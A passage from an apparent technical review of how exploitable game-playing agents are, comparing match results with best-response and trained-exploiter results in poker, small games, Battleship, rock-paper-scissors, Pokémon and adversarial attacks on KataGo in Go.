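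Ranking the agents by match results gives roughly the same order as ranking them by exploitability, and Littlerock, which lost by the most, was also the most exploitable. But the size of an agent's loss has little to do with how exploitable it is. Since the players swap seats, the value of the game is zero, and an agent's loss to Rockhopper is a lower bound on its exploitability. For PULPO that bound is about 9, while its actual exploitability is 399. Hyperborean.TBR's result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, but a best response would win 141 from it.

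PULPO's developers accepted more exploitability in exchange for winning more from weak opponents, rather than trying to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO won the part of the 2010 competition that rewarded total winnings, so this was a good decision if the aim was to beat that year's entrants. A competitor with access to PULPO's full strategy could have won far more from it than any entrant did, although Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent without such knowledge could win the full amount.

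Strategies that succeed against people can also be highly exploitable. Polaris, a program that beat professionals in 2008, used five component strategies. Each would lose between 227 and 264 thousandths of a big blind per game to a best response if played on its own.

### Solving the wrong game more accurately

Most of the competition's developers used abstraction. They grouped similar hands together to make a smaller game, computed an approximate equilibrium of that game, and played it in full Texas hold'em. They expected finer groupings to give less exploitable agents, but Waugh and others had already found counterexamples in a toy poker game in 2009. Johanson and colleagues recount that in some cases, splitting the groups further made the resulting strategy much more exploitable in the full game. A good strategy may be available in the smaller game without being an equilibrium of it.

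The new calculations for limit hold'em showed that larger abstractions were less exploitable under each of four ways of grouping hands. The University of Alberta's competition entries also became steadily less exploitable over four years. The toy game had shown that refining an abstraction could increase exploitability, but it was a poor guide to how often this would happen in limit hold'em.

The same experiments showed that running the solution method for longer could make an agent more exploitable. The standard method was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which repeatedly plays the game against itself. At each information set, it records how much better each action would have done and shifts probability towards the better ones. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the game it is solving. When that game was an abstraction, exploitability within the abstraction kept falling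 as the program ran, but exploitability in full Texas hold'em fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A developer who could measure exploitability only within the abstraction would have kept running the program and released a more exploitable agent.

Solving a game with deliberately altered payoffs could also reduce exploitability. Polaris's designers did this to make some of its components more aggressive. The component computed with each win worth 7% more was exploitable for 227, compared with 235 for the one computed from the same abstraction with the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may hide some of the errors from abstraction, but they did not establish why it worked.

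Cepheus, which the University of Alberta announced in January 2015, shows how far exploitability can fall when the solver works on the whole game. Its developers ran CFR+, a faster version of CFR, on two-player limit hold'em without grouping strategically different hands. A best response to Cepheus wins at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, less than 1% of what a best response would win against the best of the 2010 agents. A person could play Cepheus for a lifetime without showing a statistically significant advantage. This guarantee applies only to two-player limit hold'em.

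No-limit hold'em lets players choose their bet sizes, and the game tree is far too large to calculate exploitability exactly. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling therefore developed local best response, a program that uses the opponent's known strategy to infer which cards it may hold, then searches a short way ahead and uses a simple rule to estimate the value of later play. The program's winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues report that local best response beat a surprising number of past winners of the poker competition.

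Failing to beat an agent this way is weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues tested the method against an agent that chose its actions at random in a simplified no-limit game with four betting options, and it found only 65% of the available winnings. They also note that it sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise. Its short search can evidently choose a raise that looks good but turns out badly.

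### Learned agents in small games

The best-known poker programs come from equilibrium solvers, so they don't show how agents trained by reinforcement learning compare. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard policy gradient method, for 100,000 games each of Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice. They computed its exact NashConv and played it against an agent produced by 1,000 iterations of CFR+.

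In Leduc poker, the A2C agent lost to the CFR+ agent by 0.72 chips a game. The A2C agent's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that chooses every action at random. NashConv adds up what a best-responding opponent would win from each of the two seats, so the figure to compare with the 0.72-chip loss is half of 4.78, or 2.39 chips a game.

| Loss per game, averaged over seats | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice |
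|---|---|---|
| A2C agent against a best response | 2.39 | 0.79 |
| Random agent against a best response | 2.37 | 0.78 |

The CFR+ agent was practically unexploitable in Leduc, but it won only 30% of what a best response would have won from the A2C agent there. This is because, as in the Kuhn example, an equilibrium player does not change its play to target a particular mistake, and some mistakes lose nothing against it. In Liar's Dice, the CFR+ agent won 0.655 a game, more than 80% of the maximum. The match result was therefore a poor estimate of the worst case in Leduc and a reasonable one in Liar's Dice, but this difference cannot be seen from the match results alone.

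Timbers and colleagues trained the A2C agent with default settings, so it was a weak example of its kind. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* suggests that those settings matter a lot. It tested seven learning methods in five games with millions of information sets each, in 7,000 training runs. One important setting for policy gradient methods was the entropy coefficient, the size of the bonus an agent gets for keeping its choices random. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while popular software libraries use 0.01 or less. With suitable settings, three ordinary policy gradient methods matched or beat the specialised methods designed around equilibrium theory.

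One of those specialised methods was PSRO, a deep-learning version of double oracle. In abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of the 50 PSRO settings tested had an exploitability of 1, meaning a best response would win every game from either seat. Even the best tenth of settings only reached about 0.75. Double oracle is guaranteed to converge eventually, but PSRO was still highly exploitable after 10 million training steps. All the methods still seemed to be improving at that point, and the tests covered only the original version of PSRO, so the comparison does not show which method is best in the long run.

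In these games, head-to-head results ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability. This is the best evidence from exact exploitability calculations that match results can be a sensible guide. But the experimenters had already used exploitability to choose the settings and the policies that entered the matches, so the agreement does not show that choosing agents by match results alone would have produced agents that are hard to exploit.

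The language-model search by Li and colleagues comes closer to that situation. A language model repeatedly rewrote game-playing programs, and the procedure kept those that scored well against the current fixed opponent, regardless of their exploitability. The experimenters then measured exploitability exactly in three small games, adding the evolved components in different combinations.

The evolved search procedure lowered exploitability in all three games. In Leduc, it was less exploitable with 100 simulated games per move than the standard procedure was with 1,000. When it was combined with evolved rules for valuing positions and suggesting moves, exploitability averaged over the two seats was 0.907 in Leduc and 0.475 in Liar's Dice. Adding the evolved component for guessing the opponent's hidden cards or dice raised these figures to 1.207 and 0.570. That component treats the opponent's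 actions as clues, so an opponent who knows this can mislead it. Selection by match results had produced some components that made the agent harder to exploit and one that made it easier to exploit. Li and colleagues could tell them apart only because the games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

### What carries over to larger games

An exact calculation in a small game can prove that an agent can score well and still be highly exploitable, and it can isolate the effect of a single change. But how often this happens in small games is a poor guide to how often it happens in large ones. Ten million training steps, spread evenly over Leduc's 936 information sets, would visit each one more than 10,000 times. In abrupt Dark Hex, the same number of steps would provide only about one for every three information sets. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information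 Games* argues that success in Leduc means fine-tuning the probabilities in a few familiar situations, while a large game mostly requires sensible play in situations that never came up in training.

Experimenters can imitate this difficulty by withholding part of a small game. Milec and colleagues trained agents on Leduc without certain card combinations, then tested them on the complete game. Every method they tried did worse than with full training. When they withheld the situations with two queens, Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR, failed to learn a coherent strategy, and the results of two alternative methods varied widely between runs. This tests how an agent handles gaps that the experimenter chose, but in a large game the gaps depend on the agent's own training, and an opponent can look for them.

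Most of these games also have hidden information, unlike chess and Go. A poker agent that never randomises reveals information about its cards, so its exploitability depends on getting many probabilities right, and small errors often lose little. Good play in Go does not require randomising. If a Go program always chooses the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one winning sequence of moves can beat it every time by repeating them. The poker results therefore cannot show how likely a strong Go program is to have such a weakness, or how hard it would be to find.

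## Agents scored against a pool and against a trained exploiter

In games too large for an exact best response, experimenters can train an exploiter and compare the agent's results against it with those against ordinary opponents. Much of this work follows *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which attacked simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for two-player contests, such as one where a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze these agents and trained new opponents against them. The new opponents won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated. In the running contest, the adversarial blocker lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner tended to fall over. The runner did much better against this adversary, but worse against ordinary blockers, when the experimenters hid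 the blocker's position from it.

These attacks showed that an agent could do well against ordinary opponents and still lose to an exploiter. A few later studies measure several agents against both kinds of opponent, which is necessary to find out how much the two scores diverge.

### Even matches between unequally exploitable agents

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared five ways of training agents for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Four of them used the learning algorithms RNaD and MMD, each run alone and with a learned simulator of the game that supplies extra practice games. Both algorithms pull the agent towards a reference policy to keep its play from cycling. The fifth method was RNaD with a replay buffer, which reuses old games. Every method used the same number of new games from the real environment, about 1.9 million per training run.

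One of the test games was Goofspiel with 13 cards. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to 13 and uses them to bid for point cards, which appear in random order. The higher bid wins the point card, and each player learns who won but not which card the other played.

Because random choices in training can produce quite different agents from the same method, Holeček and Lisý trained each method ten times from different random seeds. They then played 20 million games between each pair of methods, so luck in individual games hardly affects the results. RNaD with the simulator and RNaD alone were level. In games between them, the version with the simulator won 49.7% at the end of training and 50.3% a third of the way through. Against each of the other three methods, the two versions' final win rates differed by no more than a percentage point.

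The exploiters did much better against plain RNaD than against RNaD with the simulator. For each trained agent and each seat, Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters with PPO, tested each over 100,000 games and kept the best result, using 200 exploiters per method. The sum of the results for the two seats approximates NashConv, which averaged 0.168 for RNaD with the simulator and 0.356 for plain RNaD. Averaged over the seats, an exploiter therefore gained about 0.08 per game against RNaD with the simulator and 0.18 against plain RNaD.

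Each exploiter trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as the finished agents. The number of steps was the same for every method, so the results are comparable, but they are lower bounds, and a longer search might raise some more than others. The search was also particularly ineffective against the agents that look safest. The attack on RNaD with the simulator failed in two of the ten training runs when scored by the average of all ten exploiters instead of the best one, meaning that the exploiters did worse than the agent's own policy would have done in their place. Some of the gap between 0.168 and 0.356 may therefore reflect how hard the weaknesses were to find rather than how much an ideal opponent could win.

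The results also vary widely between training runs. Two standard deviations is 0.139 for RNaD with the simulator and 0.291 for plain RNaD, so the ranges overlap. With ten runs of each, the averages still differ by more than three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the results are roughly normally distributed, comparing one random run of each method would give the opposite order about one time in eight, which matters to a developer who trains and releases a single agent.

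*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) reports a larger gap, but its evidence is weaker. Rubin's agents play Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The game's 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network, without searching. Rubin's agents also use a network, but they search before moving. They generate plans for the whole turn, test them against a sample of the cards the opponent might hold, and choose the plan with the best average outcome.

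Rubin reports that one search agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two appeared about equal. To measure exploitability, Rubin repeated an attack that Haluška and Schmid published against ByteRL in 2024 and also applied it to the search agents. The exploiter trained for 250 rounds against the frozen agent on a fixed set of 32 decks. Over the last five evaluations, it won an average of 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent.

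However, the 50.5% and the 61.9% come from different versions of the search agent, and Rubin warns against comparing them. The version in the even match sampled 64 possible sets of hidden cards and did not know the opponent's deck. The version under attack sampled only 16 but knew every card in the opponent's deck, though not which of them were in hand. In another of Rubin's tests, knowing the deck raised the search agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%. The version that resisted the exploiter was therefore probably stronger than ByteRL, in which case the two scores give the same ranking.

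Rubin also ran the attack only once per agent. When Rubin repeated Haluška and Schmid's attack on ByteRL, the result came very close to their 90.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. Chance could more easily explain the smaller difference between the search agents, where the exploiter won 69.3% against a version that sampled 64 sets of hidden cards and 61.9% against the version that sampled 16. More runs would be needed to tell whether the extra search made the agent easier to exploit. Rubin did not attack the version that won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL under the competition's time limit.

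### Winners that are easier to exploit

In Battleship, Holeček and Lisý found that the agents that did best in direct play were among the easier ones to exploit. Players secretly placed their ships on a 5×5 board and then fired at each other's squares. The table gives the results at the end of training, with each method's win rate averaged over the other four methods.

| Method | Average win rate | Approximate NashConv, best exploiter | Approximate NashConv, average exploiter |
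|---|---|---|---|
| RNaD with simulator | 62% | 1.169 | 0.912 |
| RNaD | 53% | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| MMD with simulator | 48% | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| RNaD with replay buffer | 48% | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| MMD | 40% | 1.022 | 0.831 |

RNaD with the simulator beat all four rivals, but by the best exploiter's result it was the second most exploitable method. Plain MMD lost to all four of its rivals but was harder to exploit than RNaD with the simulator. The exact position of RNaD with the simulator is not reliable, because the three RNaD methods are too close together to rank, and by the average exploiter's result it is only the third most exploitable. The gap in exploitability between it and plain MMD also shrinks from about 0.15 to 0.08 by that measure, which could be chance.

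The two methods that use the simulator differ much more clearly. RNaD with the simulator won 61.5% of its games against MMD with the simulator, yet the best exploiters gained 1.169 against RNaD and only 0.817 against MMD. This difference in gains is about seven standard errors, and it remains large when measured with the average exploiter instead of the best.

The rankings by win rate and by approximate NashConv diverged during training. A third of the way through, RNaD with the simulator was already beating every other agent and had the lowest approximate NashConv, at 1.199. By the end, its approximate NashConv had barely changed, while plain MMD's had fallen from 1.306 to 1.022 and that of MMD with the simulator from 1.209 to 0.817. Both MMD agents still lost to RNaD with the simulator, but by less than before. Win rates alone would have shown a developer that the leader's advantage was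 shrinking, but not that the two MMD agents had become harder to exploit.

One possible explanation is that MMD, as used here, always pulls the agent towards choosing moves at random, which may make its ship placements and shots harder to predict. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two MMD methods were the most exploitable of the five in Goofspiel.

The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark by Lanctot and colleagues has a much larger set of players, with 43 bots from programming competitions held in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and the bots can use earlier rounds to predict the opponent's next move. The table compares each player's average score per match against the pool with its average loss to the bot that does best against it.

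| Player | Average score | Loss to the best opponent in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 530 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Uniform player | 0 | 9 |
| RockBot, which always plays rock | −610 | 1,000 |

PhasenBott switches between several ways of playing, using whichever is currently the most profitable. It earns 80 points more per match than Shofar on average, but loses 112 points to its toughest opponent, while Shofar loses only 17. RussRocker4 has the eighth-highest average of the 43 bots, but loses more than half a point per round to one of them. Only four of the ten bots with the highest averages are also among the ten with the smallest losses to their toughest opponent.

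Greenberg shows that a player can have both a high average score and a small worst loss against the pool. It combines many ways of predicting the opponent and plays whichever counter-strategy has worked best so far. It has the highest average in the pool, and only a bot that plays completely at random, which averages 0, has a smaller worst loss.

One of the benchmark's learning agents used regret matching, which shifts play towards moves that would have done better so far. When it learned a separate policy for each possible outcome of the previous round, it averaged 165 points per match and lost 76 to the opponent it did worst against. When it took the previous two rounds into account, it averaged 175 and lost 149. Choosing the version with the higher average would gain about 10 points per match but nearly double the worst loss.

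With another type of player, using a larger model barely changed the average score but sharply reduced the worst loss. Lanctot and colleagues used several sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, to predict the opponent's next move, and played the move that would beat it. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 199 points and the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 201, a difference well within the noise of ten matches per opponent. But the smaller model lost 165 points to its toughest opponent, while the larger one lost 46 to its own.

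### What the pool finds and what it misses

The losses in the rock-paper-scissors table show only the weaknesses that another player in the pool can exploit. To estimate how much the table misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each bot for millions of matches, using two learning algorithms, each with a memory of 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds. The best trained exploiter won an average of 420 points per match, while the best opponent in the pool won 316, or about 75% as much.

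The pool does this well partly because many of its bots look for weaknesses during a match. They count how often the opponent plays each move, estimate which move tends to follow which, or search past rounds for repeated patterns. Simple bots also have simple weaknesses, which a pool member may exploit without looking for them. The 60/20/20 agent is one of the 43 bots, and RockBot wins 399.8 of 400 possible points per match from it.

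The 75% figure probably overstates how well the pool exploits a typical bot, because it compares total winnings over all the bots. Several bots lose nearly all 1,000 rounds to some member of the pool, so the trained exploiters could win little more against them. These bots add large amounts to both totals, which brings the ratio closer to 100%. Against most individual bots, the best pool opponent won between 50% and 100% of what the trained exploiters won.

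The trained exploiters had the advantage of practising against one known opponent. A bot in the pool has to identify its opponent during the match, and it loses rounds in the meantime. Many of the bots also try to be unpredictable, which can make them miss some available points.

PiBot has the most extreme shortfall that can be worked out without training anything. It plays a fixed sequence of moves based on the digits of pi, so anyone who knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds, which is the highest exploitability possible. The best opponent in the pool wins only 81 points from it. PiBot therefore looks safer, judged by the pool, than PhasenBott, which loses 112.

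The pool can also make a player look exploitable when it is not. The uniform player has an exploitability of zero, but Lanctot and colleagues measured a worst loss of 9. Its score in a single match has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an average over 50 matches has a standard error of 3.7. The largest of 43 such averages will typically be about 8 points above zero by chance. In the main comparison of the bots, which used 1,000 matches per pairing, a bot with the same random policy had a worst loss of 1.2. Shofar's loss of 17 also comes from that comparison, so it is much too large to explain by chance.

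An agent's score against the pool may depend on whether it trained against those same bots. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural-network agent against all 43 bots, and it averaged about 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130.

Even so, individual results within a pool can expose serious weaknesses that a rating does not show. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 agents in Pokémon's official tournament format, where two players each pick four creatures from a team of six and command two at a time. The agents included scripted bots, a language model, a network that imitates human players, and six agents trained by reinforcement learning, three of which started from the imitation network. Each pair of agents played 100 games, and the results determined the agents' ratings.

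When every agent used the same team, the highest-rated one had started from the imitation network and continued with fictitious play. Its results formed a cycle with two other agents:

- It beat an agent trained with double oracle by 83 games to 17.
- The double-oracle agent beat one trained with fictitious play from scratch by 62 to 38.
- The agent trained with fictitious play from scratch beat the top-rated agent by 83 to 17.

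The 62 to 38 result is the least certain of these, but even with only 100 games per pairing, it is more than two standard errors from an even score. Angliss and colleagues report that the results became more transitive as they trained agents on more teams.

The double-oracle agent also lost all 100 of its games to a scripted bot that picks moves by adding up a few simple scores. Even allowing for luck, this implies that the bot would win at least 97% of games in the long run. The agent is rated seventh of the 11, but these losses are enough to establish that it is almost completely exploitable, without training an exploiter.

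### Exploiters that win nearly every game

Angliss and colleagues also trained exploiters, but only against the top-rated agent from each of their training sets, which had 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. Each exploiter started as a copy of the imitation network, because one that began with random moves might never win a game and so would have nothing to learn from. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

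This result is easiest to interpret for the agent trained on a single team, because both players then have the same team and an agent with no weakness would win half its games. With several teams, some match-ups may favour one side. Angliss and colleagues define exploitability by the worst combination of teams, so part of the exploiter's success could then come from having the better team.

The experiment shows that the best agents in each pool were highly exploitable, but not that the ratings put the agents in the wrong order. Angliss and colleagues did not train exploiters against the lower-rated agents, which might also have lost every game. If exploiters won 100% of games against every agent, comparing the agents' exploitability would require another measure, such as the exploiter's training time.

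Angliss and colleagues also tested the top-rated single-team agent against three people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player. It also won some matches against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships, but the paper does not give the score. The players reported that the agent was very strong at first but played worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. Three opponents are too few to estimate how it would do against people in general, but their reports suggest that a skilled player can spot some of its weaknesses after a modest number of games, without millions of training steps.

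Researchers have also tested Street Fighter agents both ways. The FightLadder experiments, which appear in the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, gave trained agents Elo ratings and tested whether they could be exploited. The original FightLadder paper concluded that, without human knowledge or demonstrations, it was difficult to train an agent that could not be exploited. As with Pokémon, this is evidence that exploitable agents are common, but not that higher-rated agents are more exploitable than lower-rated ones.

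### Agreement, reversals and selective reporting

Holeček and Lisý tested every method against exploiters with the same budget, so the pairings in their experiments show how often the scores disagree. In Goofspiel, the winner of the direct match was also less exploitable in nine of the ten pairings. The exception was the near-tie between RNaD with and without the simulator. In Battleship, the winner was less exploitable in only three of the ten pairings.

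Two of the seven reversals in Battleship depend on differences, in either the match result or the exploitability, that are too small to be meaningful. In each of the other five, a version of RNaD beats a version of MMD that is harder to exploit, so these five are better understood as one difference between two learning algorithms in one game than as five independent cases.

In rock-paper-scissors, the two scores agree best at the extremes. Greenberg has the highest average and one of the smallest worst losses, and the five bots with the lowest averages each lose at least 997 points to some opponent. The agreement at the bottom is partly arithmetic, since a very low average implies a heavy loss to at least one opponent.

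Selective reporting could make high-scoring but exploitable agents seem more common than they are. A successful attack is a clear result and easy to publish, but a failed one may only mean that the exploiter was too weak, so researchers have less reason to write it up. The choice of agents can have a similar effect. For example, Rubin compared new agents with ByteRL, which was already known to lose to this attack.

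Researchers may also prefer the measure that favours their own method. Holeček and Lisý consider approximate NashConv a more reliable measure of quality than direct play, and in Goofspiel only approximate NashConv shows a benefit from their simulator. But they published the full results for both measures, including those for Battleship, where their most successful method in direct play did badly against exploiters. Lanctot and colleagues listed the scores of all 43 bots, so the contrast between PhasenBott and Shofar does not depend on which results they chose to publish.

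If an exploiter wins nearly every game in a large enough test, the agent has a serious weakness, however many other exploiters failed to find it. Unpublished failures would still change the estimate of how often such weaknesses occur. None of these studies chose its agents as a representative sample of the ones that researchers train, so their results cannot be used to estimate the percentage of high-scoring agents that are exploitable.

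## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The Pokémon agents that lost to exploiters could also lose to skilled people, so their weaknesses might reflect limited ability. Limited ability is a much less plausible explanation for KataGo's weaknesses, because KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

### How strong KataGo is

KataGo's neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, the program normally uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. It can also choose moves directly from the network's outputs, without searching.

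Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength by a series of comparisons. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The best network from the original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final version when both used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues used further games between KataGo networks to compare that network with the June 2022 network they attacked. They concluded that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimated its Elo rating at about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human.

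Every step in this chain assumes that strength is transitive. The starting point is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, but 20 wins out of 20 only support a win rate above 83% with 95% confidence. Using 83% instead would lower the estimate by about 120 points, which is small compared with a lead of 600 points.

### Training against a frozen program

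Wang and colleagues let their attack run KataGo's network on any position, but not read or copy its weights. The adversary's own network started with random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. KataGo had learned by playing itself. The adversary played only against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

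The adversary's search also had to change because its opponent was a different program. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search instead took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network, much as Timbers and colleagues did against a copy of AlphaZero. These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate its strength when it searches. A more accurate version ran a full KataGo search for every predicted reply, which took far too much computation for most of the experiments.

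Like the Pokémon exploiters, the adversary needed some early wins to learn from, so Wang and colleagues gave it a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. In the longer of their two main training runs, the adversary first faced a weak early version of KataGo and moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the 2022 network without search, it faced the same network with 2 visits, then 4, and eventually 131,072.

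### The passing attack

In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and either player may pass. The game ends when both pass in a row. Under the computer rules in these experiments, players score for their own stones and for empty areas that touch only their stones.

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules include no such agreement, so the stones prevented KataGo from scoring the areas around them. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary won by passing too.

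This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but KataGo won only three. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits.

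Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it passed only when passing could no longer change the result. The modified program was about as strong as the original in ordinary play, and it won all 1,000 of its games against the passing adversary. But when the researchers repeated the training against the modified program, the new adversary exploited a different and more serious weakness, which a test using only the known attack would have missed.

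The modification also created a new weakness. In some positions, called seki, whoever moves first in a contested area loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The modified program could not pass, so it sometimes had to make the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the modified KataGo but not the original.

### The cyclic attack

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary starts with a small group that appears to be lost. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. The adversary gradually surrounds this loop from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

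KataGo has many chances to save the loop. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, it could have done so as late as just before move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The table gives the results for the strongest cyclic adversary, which used 600 visits per move.

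| KataGo version | KataGo's visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Modified | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last result comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, so the adversary is still very likely to win more than half. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helps KataGo, but it does not reliably remove the weakness. When Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move, it chose a losing move in all five.

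Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted bots that played random moves near the edge or mirrored KataGo's moves, but these won almost no games against the modified program, even when it played without search. Adding a few scripted bots like these to the opponent pool would therefore not have revealed the problem.

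The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It may have lost some games because its search used KataGo's network to predict human replies, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much. An evaluator who chose KataGo's opponents by rating would have had no reason to include it.

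Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, which made the loop complete in one position and broken in the other. The best move was the same and the score was almost unchanged, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, pointed out that such loops are normally very rare. Self-play had therefore given the network little practice with them, a practical example of the coverage problem described in the theory of self-play.

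### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Wang and colleagues expected both programs to be superhuman at the settings they used. These win rates are low, but an ordinary beginner would win none of these games. The adversary's search still assumed its opponent would reply as KataGo would, so it often mispredicted these programs' moves.

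People could use the attack much more flexibly than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against someone else's KataGo bot, the strongest bot available on the server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost always beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits.

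Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several top programs, including FineArt and Sai. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, also lists Golaxy. Programs with different network weights therefore share the weakness, and a person can exploit it without access to the program's network.

### Why passing the old test was not enough

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The May 2023 network, searching with 32 visits, won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Without search, it still lost 5.9% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

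Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, with slight changes.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of defence more thoroughly. They report that the original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo, but that it won 92% of games after further training with 8% of the compute used for the defence. These figures come from the paper's introduction, which omits how much KataGo searched. The table shows results for specific amounts of search. Its last column compares the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the network it attacked.

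| Network under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The first row shows 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean KataGo became easier to exploit between 2023 and 2024. A win rate below 50% does not by itself prove that a program is exploitable, but even the lower win rates point to weaknesses because the attacks depend on blunders an amateur could avoid.

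KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks are the clearest example of what can go wrong with a fixed test. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against the December network. One used a cyclic attack and won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The other found a new weakness and won 91% at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, calls the new method the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so the adversary can rescue a group that had seemed lost.

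In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary then won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, down from 65% before, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The new network would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark made up of these two opponents.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They started from the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it for only 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the network. An attacker who already has one successful adversary can therefore adapt it with fairly little compute.

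By May 2024, KataGo had begun to release larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, so their results do not establish how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare. The same attack methods might still work, but a fair test would have to train new adversaries against those networks, because networks trained on known attacks have repeatedly defeated the old adversaries.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

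A developer could try repeating the process until no attack works. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, they first trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest from self-play, and then trained the adversary further against the improved network.

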